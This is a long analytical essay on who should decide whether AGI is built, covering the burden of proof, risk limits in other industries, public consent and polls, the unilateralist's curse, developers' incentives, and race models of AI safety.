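Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the burden of proof on the builders because he doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have survived for about 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. He therefore thinks that even well-aligned AGI could be dangerous. He appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm. In his view, this requires AGI's builders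 to show that the risks are manageable, but doesn't forbid them from building it.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak, because they could do nothing to stop an asteroid and humans perhaps could. Klotz accepts that this is the best objection to his argument. The precautionary principle, as he states it, means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, so it does not settle who must prove what.

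The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, because precautions have dangers of their own. If the builders of AGI must show that it is safe, its opponents could also have to show that delay is safe, since people will die waiting for AGI.

There are still good reasons to ask more of developers. Extinction is permanent, whereas humanity can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake. Developers are also best placed to supply the evidence because they control the models and the test results. But regulators in other industries don't demand complete proof of safety, and demanding it here would amount to a ban, since nobody can prove that a system this complex is safe.

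### Risk limits in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the American and European aviation authorities have quantified the risks they allow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs each drug trial's risks against its expected benefits rather than using a single number for all trials.

| Activity | Highest risk allowed | Who sets the limit |
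|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | About a 1 in 2 million chance a year that an accident quickly kills a person living nearby (a goal) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Industrial hazards in Britain | A 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public, and 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Health and Safety Executive |
| Large airliners | Less than a 1 in a billion chance per flight hour of each type of catastrophic system failure | American and European aviation authorities |
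| Drug trials in the United States | No fixed number, but the risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits | FDA and independent ethics boards |

The nuclear figure comes from safety goals the commission adopted in 1986. It decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death from all other accidents, which was about 5 in 10,000 a year for the average American.

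The aviation authorities also began with an overall risk. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one every 10 million hours. The authorities assumed that an airliner might have 100 types of catastrophic failure, and divided the one in 10 million chance among them. Häggström would want a limit on AI risk to work the same way, with one total for everything instead of a new allowance for each model.

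In each case, the company does much of the testing, but somebody else sets the standard. This arrangement can fail. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

By these standards, the risk from AI looks enormous. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, or at least 1% a year. That is about 100 times the highest risk that British regulators tolerate for the public, and about 20,000 times the American nuclear safety goal.

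But the comparison is rough. Engineers can test parts and study past accidents, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. The benefits also differ, since a nearby reactor supplies electricity that people could get in other ways, while AGI might save their lives. Strict limits can also cause deaths, for instance if they make nuclear power so expensive that power companies burn coal instead, which kills people through air pollution.

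Medicine offers a closer comparison, because doctors accept much higher risks for patients who would otherwise die. A bone marrow transplant can kill 10% or more of the leukaemia patients who receive it. These patients consent to the risk, and many are right to do so. American rules also allow researchers to test emergency treatments on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients, but the researchers must first consult the communities where the trial will take place and make their plans public. They must also satisfy an ethics board that the patients could benefit directly, whereas developers don't need approval from any comparable board to try to build AGI.

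### A shared gamble or a sacrifice?

In footnote 21 of his paper, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can be treated as the expected share of people who would die. One reader saw this as a problem with the whole approach. A treatment that gave 3% of people 1,400 years of life and killed the other 97% would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this treatment horrible, but the arithmetic behind Bostrom's 97% limit favours it, just as it favours accepting a 97% chance that everyone dies.

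The reader argued that the gamble is even worse, because the treatment would leave about 250 million people to continue humanity. So anyone who rejects the treatment and cares even slightly about future generations should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. His simplest model shows only whether life expectancy rises, and his fuller models include more of what matters. He added that actively killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The reader answered that the objection still applies at lower risks. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, launching is the best choice under Bostrom's basic model when the risk is still 32%. The reader argued that the same arithmetic would justify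 killing about a third of humanity to give the rest very long lives.

Bostrom is right that a shared gamble and a sacrifice differ morally. In a sacrifice, some people gain from a policy that kills others, whereas if AGI killed everyone at once, nobody would have gained from the others' deaths. Even if the victims of a sacrifice were chosen by lottery, so that everyone had the same chance beforehand, someone would then have to kill the people who lost, and could offer them nothing in return. Frick argues that a policy with several stages must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and the lottery would fail that test as soon as the victims were known.

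But a fairer gamble can still be worse. Frick's vaccines would leave almost all the children alive, while a failed launch would leave no survivors. Regulators also consider how many people could die at once. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, even if the risk to each person nearby is small. A 1% yearly chance of extinction is 50 times that limit, and extinction would kill more than 100 million times as many people.

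The gamble on AGI is also unequal. Everyone would die in the same catastrophe, but the developers decide how much risk to take and would probably receive more of the benefits. The old and the young have different amounts to lose.

### The case for going ahead without everyone's consent

Supporters of AGI can argue that everyone stands to benefit, so people would agree if they thought clearly. Doctors use similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they do so because the patient cannot answer. Most of the people whom AGI would put at risk could say what they want. If they refused because they misunderstood the benefits, the developers could try to persuade them.

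Supporters are also right that requiring unanimous consent would have prevented most of the technology people now depend on. Railway companies built the first lines without asking every villager, and most of the villagers' descendants are glad they did. This is a good objection to giving everyone a veto, but not to asking for majority consent or the approval of an elected government. Railway accidents, unlike extinction, also left survivors who could claim compensation and demand better brakes.

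The most serious reply is that people who block AGI also impose deaths without consent. Healthy children have not agreed to a launch, but dying patients have not agreed to a pause either. A government that bans AGI actively stops developers who might have saved lives, much as someone might hold back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns.

Whether it is wrong to hold back a lifeguard depends on what the rescue would do to other people. If his method had a 20% chance of killing everyone on the beach, it would be right to stop him and look for a safer one. Bengio openly accepts that waiting would delay some benefits of AGI, writing that it may be worthwhile to find the cure for cancer a bit later and invest in controlling the risks. But people who might die waiting for that cure are owed a good reason, so those who want to delay AGI have to show that the delay would make it safer, and they should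 not make it longer than that requires.

### What the public wants

Since both building AGI and blocking it affect everyone, the public's opinion matters. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States for Anthropic. Only 15% trusted AI companies "to make decisions about how AI is developed and used", the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic, 2026). About 20% trusted the federal government and 43% independent experts. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself, so this result is fairly credible.

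The same people had high hopes for AI. When asked to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. When asked to choose up to three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies, the most common answer, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Only 27% chose slowing down AI development for safety, but the other 73% did not necessarily oppose it, since they may have preferred other measures. Many more people worried about job loss (64%) than about AI "going rogue".

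A poll with more direct questions found much stronger support for limits. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults that October. In that poll, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

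These figures would probably be lower if the questions had mentioned that a delay might also postpone cures, since it is easy to tell a pollster that a product should be safe. More recent surveys show a gloomy mood but provide less evidence about how people view catastrophe. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 American adults, in which overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

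Developers also expect much faster progress in AI than the people whose consent they would need. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

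The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026. Depending on the question, 12 to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out of the results. When they repeated the public survey in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. The questions covered AI's abilities and its effects on work, not the risk of catastrophe.

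This gap makes it hard to know what the public would consent to. Most Americans do not expect the technology that Anthropic's staff think they are building, so their support for or opposition to AI today may not extend to AGI. The staff may be right, since they use the most advanced models every day, though they also have a financial interest in the company's success and hear one another's opinions. Being right about what AI will be able to do would give them a reason to tell the public what they expect, but it would not give them the authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

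Polls are better evidence that developers lack the public's permission than that they have it. Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make the decisions, so no company can credibly claim a mandate to take this risk for everyone. But even if 60% approved, that would not obviously entitle anyone to risk the lives of the other 40%, let alone those of children too young to answer. People who answer a poll also do not have to hear the arguments on each side or take responsibility for the result. An elected government has a stronger claim to decide, because voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. But the American government is accountable to only about 4% of the people who would die in a catastrophe.

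## Are the people most willing to take the risk the most likely to build AGI?

Developers who want only what is best for everyone could still launch AGI too early, because any one of them can launch it alone. If each company decides for itself, the company most willing to take the risk determines when AGI is launched.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine that 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and releases them, so the planet cools. Their real example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed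 large areas of farmland.

In their model, several actors each estimate the value of a project and go ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. Suppose the project is harmful, and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors (a measure of how widely they spread). An actor will then go ahead only if its error is more than one standard deviation too favourable, which happens about 16% of the time. If N actors decide independently, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is

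1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 58% for five actors and 82% for ten.

The mistake happens in this model even though nobody is greedy or biased, because the launch depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The winner of an auction often pays too much for the same reason. Adding a new AI company would make a mistaken launch more likely, even if it were just as careful as the existing ones.

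Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They could pool their evidence before deciding, or keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the law or a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each could ask what the project is probably worth given that nobody else wants to do it. In one version of the model, four actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

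The table shows how much the voting rule matters when five actors make independent errors. The harmful project is one standard deviation worse than neutral, and the beneficial one is one standard deviation better.

| Who has to approve | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 97% |
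| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

A vote works this well only if the errors are independent. If all five actors relied on the same misleading safety test, the harmful project would go ahead 16% of the time under any of these rules. AI companies hire one another's staff and train their models in similar ways, so they probably share many errors. A shared bias would be worse. If every actor overestimated the project's value by one standard deviation, a majority would approve the harmful project half the time, and at least one actor would want it 97% of the time.

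The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. The principle of conformity then means being slower to use a veto. But the principle only helps if people follow it, and an AI company can defeat it by launching AGI alone or by refusing to join an agreement to wait.

Bostrom and colleagues also point out that letting only the capable actors vote excludes people who could have acquired the ability to carry out the project but didn't because they thought it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among AI companies would leave out every researcher who stayed away from the field or resigned because of the danger. The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that outsiders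 may lack information that the actors cannot safely share, which could include the details of a dangerous AI model.

The main objection to conformity is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, takes this view. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. History is also a poor guide to AGI, because no past maverick could have killed everyone, and if one had, nobody would have survived to record it.

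### Optimism, hope and the willingness to gamble

The errors in the model are random, but the people who try to build AGI are not a random sample of humanity. They may think catastrophe less likely than others do, value utopia more highly, or be more willing to take risks. Developers can therefore decide to build AGI for different reasons.

Suppose an ordinary future without AGI is worth 100 points and a catastrophe is worth 0. Four people have to decide whether to build AGI.

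| Person | Catastrophe probability | Value of utopia | Expected value of building | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 150 | 120 | Build |
| Ben | 20% | 110 | 88 | Do not build |
| Cara | 5% | 110 | 104.5 | Build |
| Dan | 20% | 150 | 120 | Do not build, since he wants at least 150 before he will risk losing everything |

Ana and Ben agree about the danger but make opposite decisions. Evidence that the risk is 20% would change Cara's mind, because she would then be in Ben's position, but it would not change Ana's, since she already believes it. Ana and Dan agree on the odds and the value of utopia, and differ only in how much they are willing to gamble. People may gamble with their own savings as they like, but Ana would be risking Ben's and Dan's lives as well as her own.

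Better safety tests can correct overly optimistic estimates of the danger, but they can't measure how much other people value utopia. A company run by people like Ana could therefore test its models thoroughly, publish honest estimates of the danger, and still build something that most people would reject if they knew the odds.

The strongest claim about selection for optimism comes from opponents of the industry. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that almost all of those who did had heard the arguments about it and convinced themselves that things would be fine. This is more than a guess, because Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to many of the founders beforehand, but it assumes that the arguments are correct. If they are wrong, the founders may have been better judges of the risk. Either way, people who think AGI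 is too dangerous to build will mostly leave building it to people who disagree.

### Larry Page and the value of a future without humans

Google's co-founder Larry Page seems to have had an unusual view of what makes a good future. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between Page and Musk at Musk's 44th birthday party in California in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that people should pursue his utopia, and called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

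The details are uncertain. The journalists interviewed two of the party's guests, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). Musk has also had reasons to repeat the story. In April 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, he told a jury that the company existed because of Page's insult, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

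But Musk is not the only source for Page's opinions. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, cites the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page passionately defends digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The essay also quotes Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He said it would be OK for AI to replace humans if humans were really holding the universe back. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says in the essay that few people in AI believe such things, but that those who do hold very influential positions. His impression comes from dinners and conferences, so it is weaker evidence than a survey.

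This suggests that Page would have regarded some futures without humans as successes, while most people would call them catastrophes. It does not show that he expected AI to kill people or wanted it to. His view differs from plain optimism because someone with his values could agree with Musk about what would happen and still want to build AI. Musk did not share those values but later founded his own AI company, so a preference for humans does not guarantee restraint.

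### Money, control and longer life

Developers also gain personally from building AGI, and this could affect their judgement without their noticing. The clearest evidence about money comes from Musk's lawsuit. Local News Matters reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it. Musk's lawyer read from a journal in which Brockman had written "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company.

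Brockman said that a billion dollars would have made the hard work worthwhile. He also defended OpenAI's record, saying that its nonprofit owned a stake worth as much as $200 billion that it could use for the public good. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury did not decide who was right about the mission.

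Brockman's journal is good evidence that he thought about getting rich, but the quoted entries don't discuss the risk of catastrophe, so they aren't evidence that he misjudged it. Money also can't be a reason to accept extinction, since no one would be alive to spend it. It is more likely to make a developer resist delay, which would lower the company's value, and then look for reasons to think delay is unnecessary.

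Control seems to have mattered as much as money. According to Fortune, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in 2017, failed, and left the following year. Brockman, in his journal, called that period the "only chance we have to get out from Elon", Fortune (2026) reports. In June 2025 Musk said that AI was coming whether he worked on it or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

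Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world, and that other worried developers have justified their ambitions in the same way. This belief is convenient because it makes ambition feel like a duty. Whatever their motives, if three rival companies each believe they are the safest one to build AGI, at least two are wrong.

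The hope of a longer life is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Some developers clearly care about it. In 2023 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. But a selfish wish to live longer is not always a reason to hurry. In a rich country, a person's chance of dying within a year is roughly 0.2% at age 40 and 1% at 60. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers that risk by about 0.16 percentage points at 40, or 0.8 at 60. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties. If this were their only motive, they should be more patient than the average person alive today, for whom a year's delay must lower the risk by 0.6 points to be worthwhile.

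The prospect of dying in a catastrophe should deter developers who know the danger, but it cannot protect those who underestimate it. It therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will be careful, as people sometimes argue it does. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives the example of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded.

A conflict of interest can matter even if it causes no error. Judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own, and nobody has to prove that they would have ruled unfairly. The same reasoning supports giving someone without a stake a say over AGI, but it doesn't justify dismissing what developers say about the risk, since an argument can be sound even if the person making it has a financial interest. Critics have motives too. Musk was suing a competitor, and *Making Sense of the Death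 Race* suggests that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world.

### What studies of founders show

Research on ordinary companies somewhat supports the idea that founders like risk. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, surveyed people at four sites of a large shared workplace for innovative firms. Entrepreneurs were the most tolerant of risk, even in small gambles, and the most confident in their own abilities. Chief executives who had not founded their companies typically fell between entrepreneurs and employees on personality traits.

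People's descriptions of themselves may exaggerate the difference. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and Praag, 2016) compared entrepreneurs, managers and employees in an experiment with nearly 2,300 people. Entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the others did. In gambles for real money, however, they stood out only in being less averse to losses. The AGI gamble puts at risk everything people already have, so someone who minds losses less will need a smaller chance of utopia to accept it.

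Koudstaal, Sloof and Praag ran a related experiment with 2,058 people, reported in *Are Entrepreneurs more Optimistic and Overconfident than Managers and Employees?* They found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic by temperament. But on the overconfidence tests that paid for accuracy, entrepreneurs and managers were equally overconfident, and both were more overconfident than employees. If AI companies are similar, replacing their founders with professional managers would not make their leaders much less overconfident.

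These results apply only partly to the heads of AI companies. Most entrepreneurs in such studies risk their savings and some years of work, and a laboratory gamble for a small prize reveals little about how anyone would treat a chance of extinction. The heads of AI companies are also too few and too unusual for an average to describe them well. Amodei was a researcher before he ran a company, and Hassabis was a neuroscientist when he co-founded DeepMind. Finally, nobody has shown that these traits lead to bad decisions. Whether they predict a company's success is an open question, according to VoxEU. Even an answer to that question would not settle much, because investors can profit from nine failures and one great success, but the same record would be terrible if each failure were a catastrophe.

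Success may also select for overconfidence. Suppose that 1,000 founders each make two bold bets, and each bet has a one in ten chance of succeeding. About ten founders will win both, and each will remember many sensible people who told them they would fail. They may give less weight to the next warning, even though luck alone could have produced the same record.

### The case for trusting insiders

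The AI companies also attracted people who were unusually afraid of AI. *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (Wright, 2026) notes that their leaders were predicting disaster long before it was fashionable. Musk wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines might follow people there, which Musk had not thought of, according to Metz and colleagues.

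Some of the founders also gave up money for their principles. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind, its founders demanded a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google. Amodei and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought the company's deal with Microsoft had made it too commercial. Greed alone does not explain these choices, but people who worry about AI are not always cautious. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI could "lead to the end of the world". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes the rest of the remark, that "in the meantime, there will be great companies".

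Insiders may also judge the risk better, because they see the strongest models months before anyone else and know which safety methods have failed. Outsiders are not always more cautious. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the American president said he had no concerns about extinction, in the same week that laboratory staff called for limits. Moving the decision from those staff to the president would have given it to someone less worried. But most of the staff do not run their companies, so their concern is a better reason to listen to employees than to trust executives.

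Selection effects also apply to regulators. People who care most about preventing accidents are probably more likely to join a safety agency, just as people who care most about new technology are more likely to join an AI company. The job then rewards caution, because an official who approves a drug that kills patients may face a public inquiry, while one who delays a drug that would have saved as many will seldom hear from the families of those who died. If five such agencies each had a veto over AGI, the unilateralist's curse would work in reverse, and they would block a beneficial project 58% of the time even with no bias towards caution. A single board deciding by majority would make far fewer mistakes in both directions, as long as its members did not all come from the companies or all from the safety agencies.

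## Is it better for worried developers to build AGI than to leave it to others?

No board can yet make every AI company wait, so if one company stops on its own, the others can carry on. Worried developers therefore mainly defend building AGI by arguing that if someone will build it anyway, everyone is safer with a careful company in the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, relied on this argument in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. According to Fortune (2026), he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pressed ahead.

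The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that a developer can justify trying to build superintelligence only by pointing to someone else who might build it instead. He gives the technology a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and thinks its medical and economic benefits do not justify that risk while people know so little about building it safely. He writes that even someone who cared only about people alive today would probably do better to wait a few years.

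### When does a careful developer lower the risk?

Let q be the chance that a careful developer displaces a less careful one, by building AGI first when the less careful one would otherwise have done so. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the less careful developer wins, C the risk if the careful one wins, and A the risk that the careful developer adds by speeding up the race. Taking part lowers the total risk only if

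q × (R − C) > A.

Suppose that R is 20%, C is 12% and q is 25%. Taking part then lowers the risk by 0.25 × (20 − 12), or 2 percentage points. If the extra competition adds 3 points, the careful developer's participation raises the total risk from 20% to 21%.

A developer could lose its safety advantage by speeding up AGI only slightly. If safety research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, as in some of Bostrom's examples, bringing AGI forward by one year would raise the developer's risk from 18% to 20% (18/0.9), erasing its whole advantage. Bringing it forward by a year and a half would raise the risk by 3 points, to about 21%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, argues that a race between the United States and China would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

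The chance of displacing a less careful rival is smaller than the chance of winning. If Anthropic beat Google DeepMind to AGI and the two were equally careful, nobody would be safer. Developers can also easily overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals. If the careful developer's true risk were 18% instead of 12%, taking part would reduce the overall risk by only half a percentage point. A developer that cuts precautions to keep up raises q but narrows the gap between R and C.

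### How a race makes teams less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that can trade safety for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

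A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

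s = μ / (e × n),

or they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which μ is 2.

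| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing their own and their rivals' capabilities raises the risk because teams can then tell when taking fewer precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must do the same to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, have neither reason to take fewer precautions.

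Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

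The model is very simple. It assumes that one winner takes everything, that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, and that all teams are equally hostile to one another. Teams choose their precautions only once and cannot agree to slow down. If they could agree, secrecy might do more harm than good, because a company cannot easily keep to an agreed pace without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

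Every team in the 2013 model has the same values, so none of them represents the careful developer described in the defence. We can add a careful team by giving it an e of 0, so that it never cuts precautions, and giving the ruthless teams an e of 1. The table shows what happens if μ is 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

| Teams in the race | Safety level of each ruthless team | Chance that the careful team wins | Risk of disaster |
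|---|---|---|---|
| One ruthless | 1 | – | 0% |
| Two ruthless | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| One ruthless, one careful | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| Two ruthless, one careful | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |

A careful team makes the race much safer if it replaces a ruthless one. If it joins two ruthless teams, it makes almost no difference, because it rarely wins. If it joins a ruthless team that had no competitors, it creates a race and raises the risk from zero to 12%. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, they took some of its researchers with them, but they added a competitor without removing one. To have a good chance of winning, such a company would have to give up some of the precautions it joined the race to take.

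Fear of dying in the catastrophe may not slow developers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor, whoever caused it. In the model, the size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the competitors' decisions, and they race as if there were no risk. This makes sense if the rivals are equally careful, since stopping would not protect a company from a disaster caused by another. A developer has an extra reason to hurry if it thinks its rival is more dangerous, and a reason to let the rival win if it thinks the rival is safer.

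### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it can improve safety across the industry without winning the AI race. In part 2 of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, he writes that Anthropic set out to start a "Race to the Top" on safety. By this he means that Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, attracts talented people with responsible practices that competitors then have to match, and shares its analyses of the risks so that the public can oversee the industry better. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

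He gives an example from recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This influence would make the condition easier to meet. Suppose Anthropic's example lowered its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%. If Anthropic still had a 25% chance of displacing them and a 12% risk of its own, the total risk would be 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 12, or 16.5%. Even if faster competition added 3 percentage points, the total would be 19.5%, slightly lower than the 20% without Anthropic.

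But Amodei admits that the strategy contains "a real tension". A leading company can do more to push others to improve, yet "being ahead also accelerates the field". He concedes that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in managing this tension, but thinks its record supports the strategy as a whole because it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

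The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that its competitors follow it in both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruiting story but worries that applicants may name a practice only to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

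He also points out that a company can race to the top from second place. This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument, since Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A defender could answer that a company with weaker models attracts fewer researchers and learns about new dangers later. Anthropic therefore has to show that the extra influence it gains by leading outweighs the time the whole field loses.

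The two men also disagree about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that care can make the risk very small, R and C may be far apart, and who wins matters a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks that even the most careful company's methods may fail. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. If its methods lowered a 50% risk only to 46%, a company with a 25% chance of displacing a rival would lower the overall risk by one percentage point, and a small increase in speed could cancel that.

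### Why some insiders leave and others stay

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, rejects the argument that worried developers should build AGI rather than leave it to others. *They're 'playing with our lives'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that he had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in search of a more cautious approach. In posts on X that reached more than 100 million people, Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

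He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use. He thought rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path, and he believed there was one. The attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down, although preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

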